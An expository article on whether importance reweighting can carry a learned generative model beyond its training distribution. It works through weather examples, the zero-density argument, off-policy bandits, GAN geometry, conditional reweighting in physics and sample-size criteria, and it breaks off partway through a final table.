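# Can reweighting take a learned generative model beyond its training distribution?

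## What reweighting a generative model does

A generative model is a program that produces new examples of some kind of data, such as sentences, photographs or molecules, after training on existing examples. It draws each output at random, and some outputs are more likely than others, so the model defines a probability distribution over everything it could produce. If the possible outputs can be listed, as with texts of limited length, each has a probability. If they vary continuously, any single output has probability zero, so we use a density instead, which is a function whose integral over a region gives the probability of that region. Below, "density" refers to both cases. The support of a distribution is the region where its probability lies. When the outputs can be listed, the support is the set of outputs with probability above zero.

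Reweighting changes how much each output counts without changing the outputs themselves. If a model generates cats half as often as desired, one can count each cat twice, or generate a large batch and keep a larger share of the cats than of the other outputs. The idea predates machine learning, with forerunners in physics by 1949, and its main form is called importance sampling.

Suppose someone trains a model on a valley town's weather records, and the model outputs one day's weather at a time, either dry, showers or heavy rain. The records are the training sample, a finite list of days. The training distribution is the town's actual climate, which produced those days and which nobody observes directly. The trained model, here called the base model, has its own distribution, with density q. The target distribution, with density p, is the one we want to sample from or average under. It could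 be the climate of a wetter town up the hillside.

Any two of these can differ. The records may lack a kind of day that the climate allows, and the model may get the frequencies wrong. In *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, Grover, Song and colleagues (2019) cite theoretical results showing that learning a distribution without bias is either impossible or takes a prohibitive number of examples. Their target is the training distribution, so reweighting corrects the model's errors. The target can also be a different distribution. Microsoft's *Are all samples created equal?*, a plain-language account of the same work, mentions training data scraped from sites such as Reddit, which are themselves skewed, so a perfect copy of them would be the wrong target.

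### The importance sampling identity

Suppose one wants the average of some quantity f(x) under the target p but can only draw samples from the base model q. For a list of outcomes, the average under p is the sum of p(x)f(x) over all x. Multiply and divide each term by q(x):

E_p[f] = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x) = E_q[(p/q) f]

The last expression is an average under q, so we can estimate it from the available samples. For continuous outputs, an integral replaces the sum. The ratio w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight of x. The division makes sense only if q(x) is positive wherever p(x)f(x) is nonzero, a condition close to absolute continuity.

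In the weather example, let f be the day's rainfall.

| | Dry | Showers | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall f, in mm | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Base model q (valley) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Target p (hillside) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Weight p/q | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 |

The model's own average is 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.2 mm a day. Reweighting raises it to 0.3 × 1 × 4 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 20 = 11.2 mm, which equals the hillside's true average, 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 20. The correction is exact, even though the model has never produced a day from the hillside, because every kind of day that occurs there also occurs in the model's output.

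With T samples x_1, …, x_T from the base model, the plain estimator is (1/T) Σ w(x_i) f(x_i). Often one knows p only up to a constant factor, because the sum or integral that would make it add up to one is too large to compute. The self-normalised estimator gets round this by dividing by the total weight:

Σ w(x_i) f(x_i) / Σ w(x_i)

Any constant factor in the weights cancels between the numerator and denominator. *Importance sampling*, a course chapter from the University of Arizona, proves that this estimator converges to the correct value as the number of samples grows, and notes that it is slightly biased when that number is finite. Owen (2018) points out in *Monte Carlo* that the denominator also requires q to be positive wherever p is, even at points where f is zero. The plain estimator does not require this at those points.

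In classical statistics, the person running the calculation can choose a q that visits the region of interest. The Arizona chapter estimates how often a random walk whose steps average −1 climbs past 10 before it drops past −5. None of a million simulated walks did. Sampling ten million paths from a walk with no drift, and weighting each path by its likelihood ratio, gave a probability of about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Someone who reweights a trained generative model can't choose q this way, because training has already fixed it.

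### From weighted averages to samples

Weighted averages are of little use to a person who wants an actual picture or paragraph. Sampling-importance-resampling, or SIR, turns the weights into samples. According to *On convergence of importance sampling and other properly weighted samples*, Rubin introduced it in 1987 and Smith and Gelfand supplied a proof in 1992. Its steps are short:

1. Draw T samples x_1, …, x_T from the base model.
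2. Compute a weight w(x_i) for each.
3. Pick one of the T, giving x_i the probability w(x_i) / Σ w(x_j), and return it.

Suppose T = 10 and the weather model produces five dry days, three with showers and two of heavy rain, though ten real draws would rarely match these proportions exactly. The weights add up to 5 × 0.4 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 2.5 = 10. The two days of heavy rain account for 5 of that 10, so step 3 returns heavy rain half the time, as the hillside climate requires. With T = 1, the procedure returns its only draw whatever the weight, so the output follows the base model. Grover and colleagues note that as T grows without limit, the output's distribution converges to the base density times the weight, suitably rescaled. The output is always one of the T draws from the base model, but a larger T makes its distribution more accurate and takes more computing time. How large T must be depends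 on how far apart p and q are. In *A Stochastic EM Algorithm with Sampling-Importance Resampling for Missing Data in Regression* (2026), 100 draws were enough for a proposal suited to the problem.

Several familiar ways of getting better outputs from a model have the same form, a base density times a weight.

Rejection sampling draws x from q and keeps it with probability p(x)/(M·q(x)), where M is at least as large as every weight. The samples it keeps follow p exactly. In the weather example M = 2.5, so it keeps every day of heavy rain, 40% of the days with showers and 16% of the dry ones. Owen notes that the method requires a known upper bound on the weights.

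Conditioning on an event gives every output in the event the same weight, 1 divided by the event's probability, and gives all other outputs weight zero. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) studies this for a language model whose answers a program marks as valid or invalid, and calls the result the filtered model. The filtered model keeps the base model's relative odds among valid answers. Of all distributions that yield only valid answers, it is the closest to the base model in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

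Exponential tilting multiplies q(x) by exp(βr(x)), where r is a reward and β sets the strength, and then rescales so that the total is one.

Best-of-N selection draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. When ties have probability zero, this reweights each output x by N·F(x)^(N−1), where F(x) is the probability that a fresh draw scores no higher than x. The factor N appears because any of the N draws could be x, and F(x)^(N−1) is the probability that the other N − 1 all score lower. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) derives this ratio formally. Since F is at most one, best-of-N never multiplies any output's density by more than N.

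Applied to the valley model, with rainfall as the reward, the methods give these probabilities:

| | Dry | Showers | Heavy rain | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Rejection sampling towards the hillside | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.4, 1, 2.5 |
| Conditioning on rain | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0, 2, 2 |
| Tilting, β = 0.1 per mm | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.41, 0.62, 3.05 |
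| Best of two | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.5, 1.3, 1.8 |

Tilting lowers the share of showers, while best-of-two raises it. The tilt depends on the size of the reward, and 20 mm is much larger than 4 mm. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards, so its row would be the same if heavy rain meant 200 mm. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) treats best-of-N as a tilt by rank. The two methods can still produce the same distribution. Balasundaram and Rameshwar give an example in which the base model is uniform between 0 and 1 and the reward grows as the logarithm of the output y. When the tilt's strength is matched to N, both methods produce the density N·y^(N−1).

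### Weights from a classifier

Tilting, conditioning and best-of-N get their weights from a reward or rule that someone supplies. When the target is known only through examples, such as a folder of real photographs, there is no formula for its density p, and often none for the model's density q either. Grover and colleagues mention variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, two families of image model that produce samples easily but have intractable or ill-defined densities.

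Their answer is to train a classifier. Mix examples from the target with samples from the base model, and train a network to output c(x), the probability that x came from the target. Let γ be the number of model samples divided by the number of target examples. By Bayes' rule, a perfect classifier's odds c(x)/(1 − c(x)) equal p(x)/q(x) divided by γ, so

w(x) = γ · c(x) / (1 − c(x))

If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of real and generated samples, an output it rates 80% likely to be real gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The calculation uses neither the data's density nor the model's. Grover and colleagues demonstrated this by fitting a single bell curve to synthetic points drawn from a mixture of two. The classifier's estimates got closer to the ideal ones as the number of points grew. With the right weights, samples from a single bell curve can form a distribution with two peaks.

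On real data, the gains from weighting were uneven. The image tests used two models of the time, PixelCNN++ and SNGAN, both trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Their output was scored by Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a batch of images is from real ones (lower is better). Weighting lowered the score from 58.70 to 55.83 for PixelCNN++ and from 20.40 to 17.29 for SNGAN. Real photographs scored against other real photographs get 5.20. In a separate test on handwritten characters, adding generated examples to a classifier's training set left its accuracy almost unchanged (66.03% without them, 66.00% with them), while adding the same examples with weights raised it to 68.18%. The largest correction came in robot simulation. For a simulated swimmer, the true return of a control policy was 36.7. A learned simulator estimated it at 100.4, and weighting changed the estimate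 to 25.7, which was still off but much closer.

The classifier also introduces errors. Generated images often contain small artefacts, and a classifier that detects them will give the image a very high probability of being fake, which pushes its weight towards zero. Grover and colleagues found acceptable handwritten characters near the bottom of the ranking, possibly because of a stray blurry speck. Where the weighted scores still fall short of the real ones, as the image scores did, the paper suggests using a stronger classifier or more real data. The extra data is "in case the generative model fails the full support assumption", meaning that the target contains things to which the model gives no probability.

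### The argument from zero density

That assumption turns up across the literature on reweighting. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), a theoretical study of best-of-N, includes a coverage condition to rule out cases where the base model excludes the best outputs entirely. If reweighting needs such a condition, one may suspect that a trained model has a hard boundary which no steering can cross. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

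1. Reweighting multiplies the base model's density at each output by a finite weight.
2. Zero times a finite number is zero, so an output with zero density under the base model still has zero density afterwards.
3. A learned model has zero density outside the support of its training distribution.
4. Steering a model amounts to reweighting it.

The first two claims are about arithmetic. The claim about learned models concerns what training does to a network, and one can test it by looking at what trained models produce. The claim about steering covers many engineering methods, from picking the best of several drafts to further training. Dymetman, for example, interprets the evidence on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers as a sign that this training mostly concentrates probability on solutions the base model already had.

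If all four assumptions hold, reweighting cannot make a learned model produce an output that its training distribution could not have produced. For example, a weather model trained on a valley where it never snows gives snow a probability of zero, so neither rewarding snow nor drawing a million samples will produce a snowy day.

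## Why reweighting cannot raise a zero density

Reweighting replaces the probability q(x) of each outcome x with w(x)q(x)/Z, where w(x) is the weight and Z is the sum of w(x)q(x) over all outcomes. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. Snow has q(x) = 0 in the valley model, so its new probability is w(x) × 0 / Z, which is zero for any finite weight.

For continuous outputs that line proves too little, because every individual output has probability zero to begin with. The claim has to concern regions of outputs. Let A be any region with q(A) = 0, and let w be any weight function that is finite everywhere, never negative, and has a positive, finite average Z under the base model. The probability of A after reweighting is

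(1/Z) ∫_A w(x) q(x) dx

If w never exceeds some number n, the integral is at most n · q(A), which is zero. If w is finite at every output but has no upper bound, we can cap it at n. The capped integral is zero for every n, and by the monotone convergence theorem it converges to the uncapped integral as n grows, so the uncapped integral is also zero.

This proves the second premise, that reweighting leaves a zero density at zero. The first premise is nearly true by definition, since rejection sampling, conditioning, tilting and best-of-N selection all multiply the base density by a finite weight.

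Repeated reweighting cannot raise a zero density either. If the first round multiplies the density by w(x) and the second by v(x), the result is the same as one round with the finite weight v(x)w(x). The same reasoning applies to any finite number of rounds.

Choosing the weights after looking at the samples does not help either. A procedure that draws T outputs and returns one of them can return something in A only if at least one draw landed in A, which has probability at most T · q(A) = 0. This bound holds for any selection rule, even one that nobody could write down as a formula, such as an editor picking her favourite out of a hundred drafts.

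If outputs are continuous and the strength β of an exponential tilt grows without bound, the distribution can concentrate towards the single best output, which had probability zero under the base model. No finite β reaches this limit. The limit also stays within the base model's support, because the model could already generate outputs arbitrarily close to the best one.

### Covered and uncovered mass

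Mathematicians call a target P absolutely continuous with respect to a base distribution Q when every region with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. The usual notation is P ≪ Q. Song and Ermon (2020), in *Bridging the Gap Between f-GANs and Wasserstein GANs*, use the equivalent condition that the Radon–Nikodym derivative dP/dQ exists. This derivative is the general form of the ratio p(x)/q(x). It is a function w for which

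P(A) = ∫_A w dQ for every region A

Song and Ermon also define the set of all valid density ratios over Q, which are the non-negative functions that average to one under Q. Reweighting Q by any of these functions gives a probability distribution, and every distribution that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q can be obtained this way. Correct weights therefore exist for a target distribution exactly when it is absolutely continuous with respect to Q.

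When the condition fails, it usually fails for only part of the target. By the Lebesgue decomposition theorem, any target splits uniquely into a covered part, which is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, and an uncovered part, which lies entirely on a region where Q has probability zero. The uncovered mass, u, is the probability that the target puts on the uncovered part.

For example, suppose we add snow to the valley model's list of possible weather, and the target is a town high enough to get snow on a tenth of its days.

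| | Dry | Showers | Heavy rain | Snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target p (mountain) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Base model q (valley) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| True weight p/q | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | undefined | |
| Weighted probability | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| After self-normalising | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0 | 1 |

The average weight under the base model is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.9. It would be 1 with full coverage, and the shortfall of 0.1 equals the uncovered mass.

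Total variation distance measures how far the reweighted distribution is from the target. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each outcome, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities they give any event. Here the differences are 0.044, 0.033, 0.022 and 0.1, which add up to 0.2, so the distance is 0.1. No other weights can reduce it, because every reweighted version of the valley model gives snow probability zero while the target gives it 0.1, so the distance is always at least 0.1.

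The untouched valley model is also exactly 0.1 away from the mountain town, so reweighting gained nothing by this measure. It redistributed the error. The valley model puts all the probability missing from snow onto dry days, whereas the reweighted model spreads it proportionally over dry days, showers and heavy rain, so that they have the correct relative odds of 4 to 3 to 2.

Kullback–Leibler divergence penalizes the same failure much more heavily. It is an f-divergence, a family that Song and Ermon define as infinite whenever absolute continuity fails. The divergence from the target to the model is infinite if the model lacks snow, and it would still be infinite if the mountain had only one snowy day in a billion. We can therefore tell from an infinite value that something is missing, but not how much.

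Absolute continuity can also fail when the model lacks nothing of practical value. Suppose a model draws daily rainfall from a smooth density over all amounts from zero upwards, but a tenth of days in the target climate have exactly 0 mm. The model never outputs exactly zero, so the uncovered mass is 0.1. Yet reweighting its samples can put a tenth of the probability below 0.01 mm, which is too little rain for any gauge to detect.

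### What self-normalising hides

In the mountain example, the weighted probabilities add up to 0.9, so a tenth is missing. Dividing by the total weight turns 0.9 into 1, which removes the only sign of trouble and leaves a proper probability distribution with sensible relative odds. The problem can't be seen in the individual weights either, because snow never appears among the samples and nobody computes a weight for it. The weights that do appear are 0.8 and 1.

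The check is often unavailable because the target is known only up to an unknown constant factor c. If the model has zero density on a tenth of the target's mass, the average weight is then 0.9c, which can't be distinguished from full coverage with a different constant.

Whether the gap matters depends on what is being estimated. The plain estimator needs coverage only where f(x)p(x) is not zero, but the self-normalised one needs it wherever p(x) is not zero. For the share of dry days in the mountain town, f is 1 on dry days and 0 on all others, so the missing snowy days would add nothing. The plain estimator gives the correct share, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, but the self-normalised one gives 0.444. For the share of snowy days, both give zero, although the true share is 0.1.

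The size of the errors follows from the decomposition. With unlimited samples, the plain estimator misses exactly the sum of p(x)f(x) over the uncovered region. The self-normalised estimator instead converges to the target's average over the covered region alone, so its error is

u × (average of f over the covered part − average of f over the uncovered part)

If snowy days in the mountain town are on average as windy as the other days, the self-normalised estimate of wind speed is correct even though the snowy days are missing, while the plain estimate is 10% too low. Neither estimator is safer in general, because each can be off by up to u for a quantity between 0 and 1.

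### Actions that nobody logged

Recommender systems have the same problem, and the damage there is easy to measure. The system shows each user a product and records whether the user buys it. The company then wants to know how a new selection rule would have done, without trying it on customers. The standard method multiplies each logged reward by the probability that the new rule would have shown that product, divided by the probability that the old rule showed it. This is importance sampling with the old rule as the base model, and it fails for products that the old rule never showed, which can be most of a large catalogue.

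Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, proved that the estimator's bias equals minus the expected reward the new rule would collect from products with no chance of appearing in the log. In effect, the estimator counts each of those products as earning zero. If rewards run from 0 to 1, zero is the worst possible reward, so the estimate undervalues these products. If rewards run from −1 to 0, zero is the best possible reward, so a learner that relies on the estimate will tend to favour products the log has no information about.

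In their example, rewards range from −1 to 0, a good rule is worth −0.1, and a bad rule is worth −0.7. If the bad rule makes at least 60% of its choices among products that were never logged, its estimated value can be 0.6 too high, which would match the good rule's value. The learner may then pick the bad rule even with infinite data. More generally, in the worst case the loss is at least the range of the rewards multiplied by the largest share of choices that any candidate rule makes among unlogged products. Controlling the variance of the weights does not fix this, because the error is a bias.

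Sachdeva and colleagues also proved that the expected average weight and the new rule's probability of choosing an unlogged product add up to one, which is the identity behind the 0.9 in the weather example. Because the log records the old rule's exact probabilities, there is no unknown constant, and the company can estimate the missing share from the log alone. The guarantee on this estimate is loose. If the rarest logged product had a probability of 1%, the bound would require about 7.4 million log entries to put the average weight within 0.05 of its true value with 95% confidence. In their tests, however, the estimate approached the right value as the log grew.

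The paper compares several remedies, each of which needs something that the weighted rewards do not provide.

| Remedy | What it needs from outside | Result in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid unlogged products | The old rule's probabilities for every user, including while the new rule is running | Poor, probably because it often forbade the best product |
| Assume unlogged products earn the lowest reward | A known lower limit on the reward | Usually better than forbidding them |
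| Predict the missing rewards with a regression model | A model that stays accurate outside the logged choices | Good with a good model, much worse when the model had fewer input features |
| Cap the share of unlogged products a rule may choose | The logged probabilities and a tolerance for risk | Good on both data sets |

The tests used a set of credit-card records and a set of small photographs, where choosing a label for a photograph was treated as choosing an action. The researchers created gaps by setting every probability below 0.01 to zero. The ordinary estimator got worse as the gaps grew, and it did much worse when the rewards were shifted from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0. A doubly robust estimator, which combines regression with weighting, did well on both data sets, but it too got worse when the regression model had less information.

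None of these remedies recovers an unlogged product's reward by weighting the log. They avoid the product, guess its reward or limit how often the rule can choose it. The company can still show unlogged products under a new rule, because they are in its catalogue. Someone reweighting a generative model that never produces snow has no such list of snowy days to draw from.

### The assumption of full support in practice

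The analysis of classifier weights by Grover and colleagues starts from the assumption that the training distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to both the model and its weighted version. The assumption is necessary for the result they prove. Weighting reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model by

E_p[log w] − log E_q[w]

so it helps exactly when the average log-weight of real examples exceeds the logarithm of the average weight of generated ones. If the model fails to cover some of the data, the divergence is infinite before and after weighting, and there is no reduction to calculate.

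The 2019 experiments do not show how well the assumption held. The paper reports that weighting reduced the bias by 23.35% for PixelCNN++ and 13.48% for SNGAN, averaged over three measures of image quality. On one of those measures, the Inception Score, where higher is better, PixelCNN++ rose from 5.16 to 6.68 and SNGAN from 8.33 to 8.57, while real photographs score 11.09. The remaining gap could come from uncovered mass, an imperfect classifier, or both, and the scores alone cannot show which.

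The handwriting experiment is similarly ambiguous. A character classifier trained on generated examples alone reached 44.31% accuracy, and weighting the examples raised that only to 44.81%, far below the accuracy with real examples. Weighting helped much more when the training set also included the real examples. This could be because the generated characters lacked something that no weight could supply, or because many of them were of poor quality.

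In the robot simulations, weighting cut the error in estimated returns by an average of 50.25% across three tasks. For a simulated humanoid learning to stand up, most of the error remained: the true return was 14,170, and weighting raised the learned simulator's estimate only from 8,417 to 9,372. Missing support is a particular danger in this setting because a trajectory's weight is the product of the weights of its steps, and the simulator can reproduce a real trajectory only if it covers every step. If a simulator failed to cover just 1% of the probability at each step, then over the 100 steps used in these experiments it would miss 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of the real trajectories. The experiments did not measure the gap at each step, so this calculation illustrates how fast a gap can grow but does not explain the humanoid result.

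### Thin surfaces that miss each other

The uncovered mass may be close to 100% for some image models. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a short list of random numbers into an image. Suppose it starts from 100 random numbers and produces a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which takes 3,072 numbers to describe. All its outputs lie on a surface with at most 100 dimensions inside a 3,072-dimensional space. Real photographs plausibly lie on a thin surface of their own, because nearly every random arrangement of pixels looks like static.

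Two low-dimensional surfaces in a high-dimensional space usually overlap very little, if at all. Two flat sheets in a room cross along a line, which has no area and so contains none of the probability spread over either sheet. Two curves in a room usually miss each other. In general, surfaces of dimension a and b in a space of dimension D meet in a set of dimension a + b − D, and if that number is negative, they typically do not meet. This is the case for two 100-dimensional surfaces in a 3,072-dimensional space, where the number is −2,872.

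*Latent reweighting, an almost free improvement for GANs* (Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues, 2021) uses this geometry, taken from earlier work by Arjovsky and Bottou, to criticise methods that weight GAN samples by a density ratio. If the surfaces overlap only in a set of probability zero, the correct weight is zero for almost every generated image. Sampling-importance-resampling would then have to choose among candidates whose weights are all zero, and rejection sampling would reject everything.

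Yet density-ratio weights improved the scores in Grover and colleagues' experiments, probably because a real classifier never learns the exact ratio. It trains on a limited number of examples and its output varies smoothly, so it gives images that look nearly real a moderately high score instead of zero. These weights rate quality but lack the guarantee that comes with true density ratios. If so, the stronger classifier that Grover and colleagues recommend could make the results worse, because a perfect one would separate the two surfaces completely and drive every weight to zero.

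Issenhuth and colleagues train a network to choose weights that minimise the Wasserstein distance between the reweighted model and the data, instead of using the density ratio. This distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it stays finite when the distributions lie on surfaces that don't meet, and it is small when those surfaces are close. An image just off the surface of real photographs can therefore receive a high weight. In a two-dimensional test with real data on four separate pieces, the density-ratio method kept only the places where the model's output crossed the data and discarded about half of the output. The Wasserstein method kept a different selection, which fitted the data better.

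The paper's method does not add to the model's support. By a theorem in the paper, no reweighting gets closer to the training examples than one that matches each example to the nearest output the model can produce and puts equal weight on these outputs. If a photograph of a church is far from everything the model can generate, reweighting cannot reduce the distance between the photograph and the nearest image the model can generate.

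The image results are consistent with this. Precision is the share of generated images that look like real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the model can match. On a model of celebrity faces, density-ratio weighting raised precision from 74.2% to 79.5% and lowered recall from 60.7% to 57.3%. With the Wasserstein weights, precision was 80.4% and recall was 55.7%. Both methods also raised precision and lowered recall on a model of churches. Reweighting improved the average image by discarding bad ones, but reduced variety. Measured recall need not always fall, because giving more weight to a rare but real kind of image could make that kind more likely to appear in a test sample.

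The rule about dimensions in the geometric argument assumes that the two surfaces have no special relation to each other, but training pushes the model's surface towards the data. The argument also assumes that outputs lie exactly on a surface. A model that adds a little random noise to every pixel spreads its density over the whole space, and a language model whose softmax gives every possible next word a positive probability has no exact zeros of this kind. Even for a GAN, the two surfaces can miss each other by a distance too small to see, so a GAN can have an uncovered mass of 100% and still produce excellent pictures.

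### Filling a gap in simulated data

Particle physicists sometimes know exactly which regions their samples don't cover. They simulate a collision in two stages. A generator produces the particles, and a detector simulation turns them into instrument readings. Accurate detector simulation is slow, so physicists may not have run it for some energy ranges.

Nachman and Thaler (2021), in *Neural Conditional Reweighting*, first built such a hole. They drew true values from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 and removed everything between 1.5 and 2. The target was a slightly wider bell curve, with about 8% of its probability in the missing range. Ordinary reweighting, which they call marginal reweighting, closely matched the target outside the hole, but inside it there were no events to count more heavily. They call the task impossible for this method, which follows from the proof.

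Nachman and Thaler's alternative, conditional reweighting, did produce events across the whole range, because it changed the base model to one that covers the target. It uses two samples with the hole, one from the accurate detector simulation and one from a fast, cruder simulation. A neural network learns from these how the two simulations' detector readings differ for a particle of a given energy. Nachman and Thaler then apply the resulting weights to a third sample, which comes from the fast simulation and has no hole. Every event in the missing range comes from that third sample, and the weights only adjust the detector readings.

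They repeated the test with simulated jets, which are sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. They removed collisions with an energy scale between 1.4 and 1.8 TeV from the accurate sample and from the fast sample used to learn the weights. They kept these collisions only in the third sample, which also came from the fast simulation. Marginal reweighting was again inaccurate near the gap, while conditional reweighting gave a smooth curve across it. The comparison was less exact than in the artificial test because no accurate simulation of the target existed, so they substituted a larger sample without the gap, to which they applied marginal reweighting.

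The network still has to estimate the weights inside the hole. It was not trained on the accurate detector's readings for those energies, so it interpolates from the energies on either side. That works if the difference between the two detectors changes smoothly with energy. Conditional reweighting also matched the target in a harder test, where the target lay mostly beyond the edge of the accurate sample, but the two detectors behaved so similarly there that the correct weights were nearly constant. Nachman and Thaler warn that any such extrapolation needs careful validation. In their test without a hole, marginal reweighting was more precise than conditional reweighting.

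## When the density is small but not zero

The limit proved above holds only where the base model's density is exactly zero. Suppose the valley model produces snow on one day in 10,000, while the mountain town gets snow on one day in ten. Correct weights then exist for every kind of weather, and a snowy day has a weight of 0.1/0.0001 = 1,000. With unlimited samples, reweighting would reproduce the mountain climate exactly.

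With limited samples, snow may never turn up. If an output, or a group of outputs, has probability s under the base model, the chance that n independent draws include it at least once is

1 − (1 − s)^n

This probability is close to ns when ns is small. A thousand draws from the valley model include snow with probability 9.5%, and 10,000 draws include it with probability 63%. The same formula gives a language model's chance of at least one correct answer in n attempts, where s is its chance on a single attempt.

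About nine in ten runs of 1,000 draws contain no snowy days, so the estimated share of snowy days is zero. Most of the other runs contain one snowy day, and the plain estimator then puts the share at 1,000/1,000, or 100%. Its average over many runs is the correct 10%, but no single run comes close to that. With one snowy day, the self-normalised estimator gives about 53%. Reducing the standard error to 3 percentage points takes around 100,000 draws, which would include about ten snowy days.

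Best-of-N needs a similar number of samples. Its weights never exceed N, so N must be at least 1,000 to make snow as common as it is in the mountain town.

### How many samples are enough

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the target to the base model is the average of the natural logarithm of the weight, over outputs drawn from the target:

L = KL(p‖q) = E_p[log w]

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that reweighting needs roughly exp(L) samples, where L is the average log-weight of outputs drawn from the target. Reweighting works with many more samples than that and fails with many fewer. The result requires that the log-weights of outputs drawn from the target are usually close to L.

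To see why fewer samples fail, suppose we draw n = exp(L − t) of them for some positive t. Weights average to one under the base model, so each draw has a weight above exp(L − t/2) with probability at most exp(−(L − t/2)). The chance that any of the n draws exceeds this threshold is at most n times that, or exp(−t/2). But if log-weights concentrate around L, nearly all of the target's probability lies on outputs with weights that large. The sample then contains almost none of these outputs, and its average weight comes out close to zero instead of one.

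Self-normalising makes the average weight equal to one but does not improve the sample. Suppose we use it to estimate the probability, under the target, that an output's weight is at most exp(L − t/2). The true probability is close to zero, but with probability at least 1 − exp(−t/2), every output in the sample has a weight that small, and the estimate is exactly 100%.

For the other half of the theorem, take n = exp(L + t) and set aside the outputs with weights above exp(L + t/2). The remaining weights are small enough for ordinary averaging to work. The outputs set aside add an error that depends on how much of the target's probability they hold. Together these give the bound

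average error ≤ ‖f‖ · (exp(−t/4) + 2√P_p(log w > L + t/2))

where ‖f‖ is the root-mean-square size of f under the target. The bound is loose. Bringing the first term down to 0.05 takes t = 12, or about 160,000 times exp(L) samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis made no attempt to optimise it, and their theorem is best read as fixing the order of magnitude.

Log-weights tend to concentrate when an output has many roughly independent parts, because the log-weight is then a sum of many terms. Its average grows in proportion to the number of parts, but its spread grows only with the square root of that number. One of their examples reweights 100 flips of a fair coin to imitate a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Here L is about 8.2, so the theorem suggests around 3,700 samples. The log-weight has a standard deviation of about 3.9, so the number actually needed could be about 50 times higher or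 lower.

### The chi-squared criterion

An older approach uses the variance of the weights. Let ρ be the average squared weight under the base model, which equals the average weight under the target. Then ρ − 1 is the chi-squared divergence. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020) show in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* that when the self-normalised estimator uses n samples to estimate the average of any quantity between −1 and 1, its mean squared error is at most 4ρ/n. A sample much larger than ρ is therefore always enough for such quantities.

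For the coins, ρ is 1.16¹⁰⁰, or about 2.8 million, while exp(L) is 3,700. They differ because L averages the logarithm of the weight, so a weight of a million counts as about 14, while ρ averages the weight itself and can depend almost entirely on a few rare outputs. By Jensen's inequality, exp(L) is never larger than ρ.

The right criterion depends on what counts as a good estimate. If most runs need only be roughly right, and the log-weights concentrate, the relevant number is exp(L). If the mean squared error must be small, it is ρ, because rare runs with enormous errors also matter. Sanz-Alonso and Wang also prove that, with samples much smaller than ρ, the estimate of some bounded quantity fails with high probability, but only when the variance of the weight under the target is less than ρ². For the coins, that variance is more than 10,000 times ρ², so this result does not apply.

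ρ can be infinite even when exp(L) is small. In *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, Sanz-Alonso (2016) considers a bell curve with variance 1 as the base model and a wider one as the target. If the target's variance is 2 or more, ρ is infinite, and the average weight has infinite mean squared error however many samples are drawn. But at variance 2, L is 0.15 and the log-weights vary little, so a moderate sample usually gives a reasonable answer. Sanz-Alonso recommends the chi-squared criterion when ρ is finite, because it gives the stricter requirement for quantities as sensitive as the weight itself, and the KL criterion when ρ is infinite.

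The two criteria can also agree closely. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) compares them on methods for estimating the probability of rare events in systems with a little random noise. The standard method moves the sampling distribution to the most likely way for the event to happen. Under both criteria, the sample size it requires grows as one over the square root of the noise strength, and the KL figure is at most 2/e, or 74%, of the chi-squared one. The rarest event in the paper's first example had an estimated probability of 5 × 10⁻²⁰³. Sampling directly from the original system would take about 2 × 10²⁰² draws, one over that probability. Li and colleagues could use 100,000 simulated paths because they were free to choose a better distribution to sample from.

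### A small shift in 100 dimensions

Suppose a base model outputs 100 independent numbers, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target raises every mean by δ. The log-weight of an output x is m·x − |m|²/2, where m is the vector of shifts. Under the target, the log-weight has mean |m|²/2 = 50δ² and standard deviation |m| = 10δ, while ρ = exp(|m|²) = exp(100δ²).

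| Shift δ per dimension | L | exp(L) | One standard deviation of log-weight either side | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.125 | 23 | 2 to 280 | 520 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 2.7 × 10⁵ | 1.8 × 10³ to 4.0 × 10⁷ | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1.0 | 50 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ to 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

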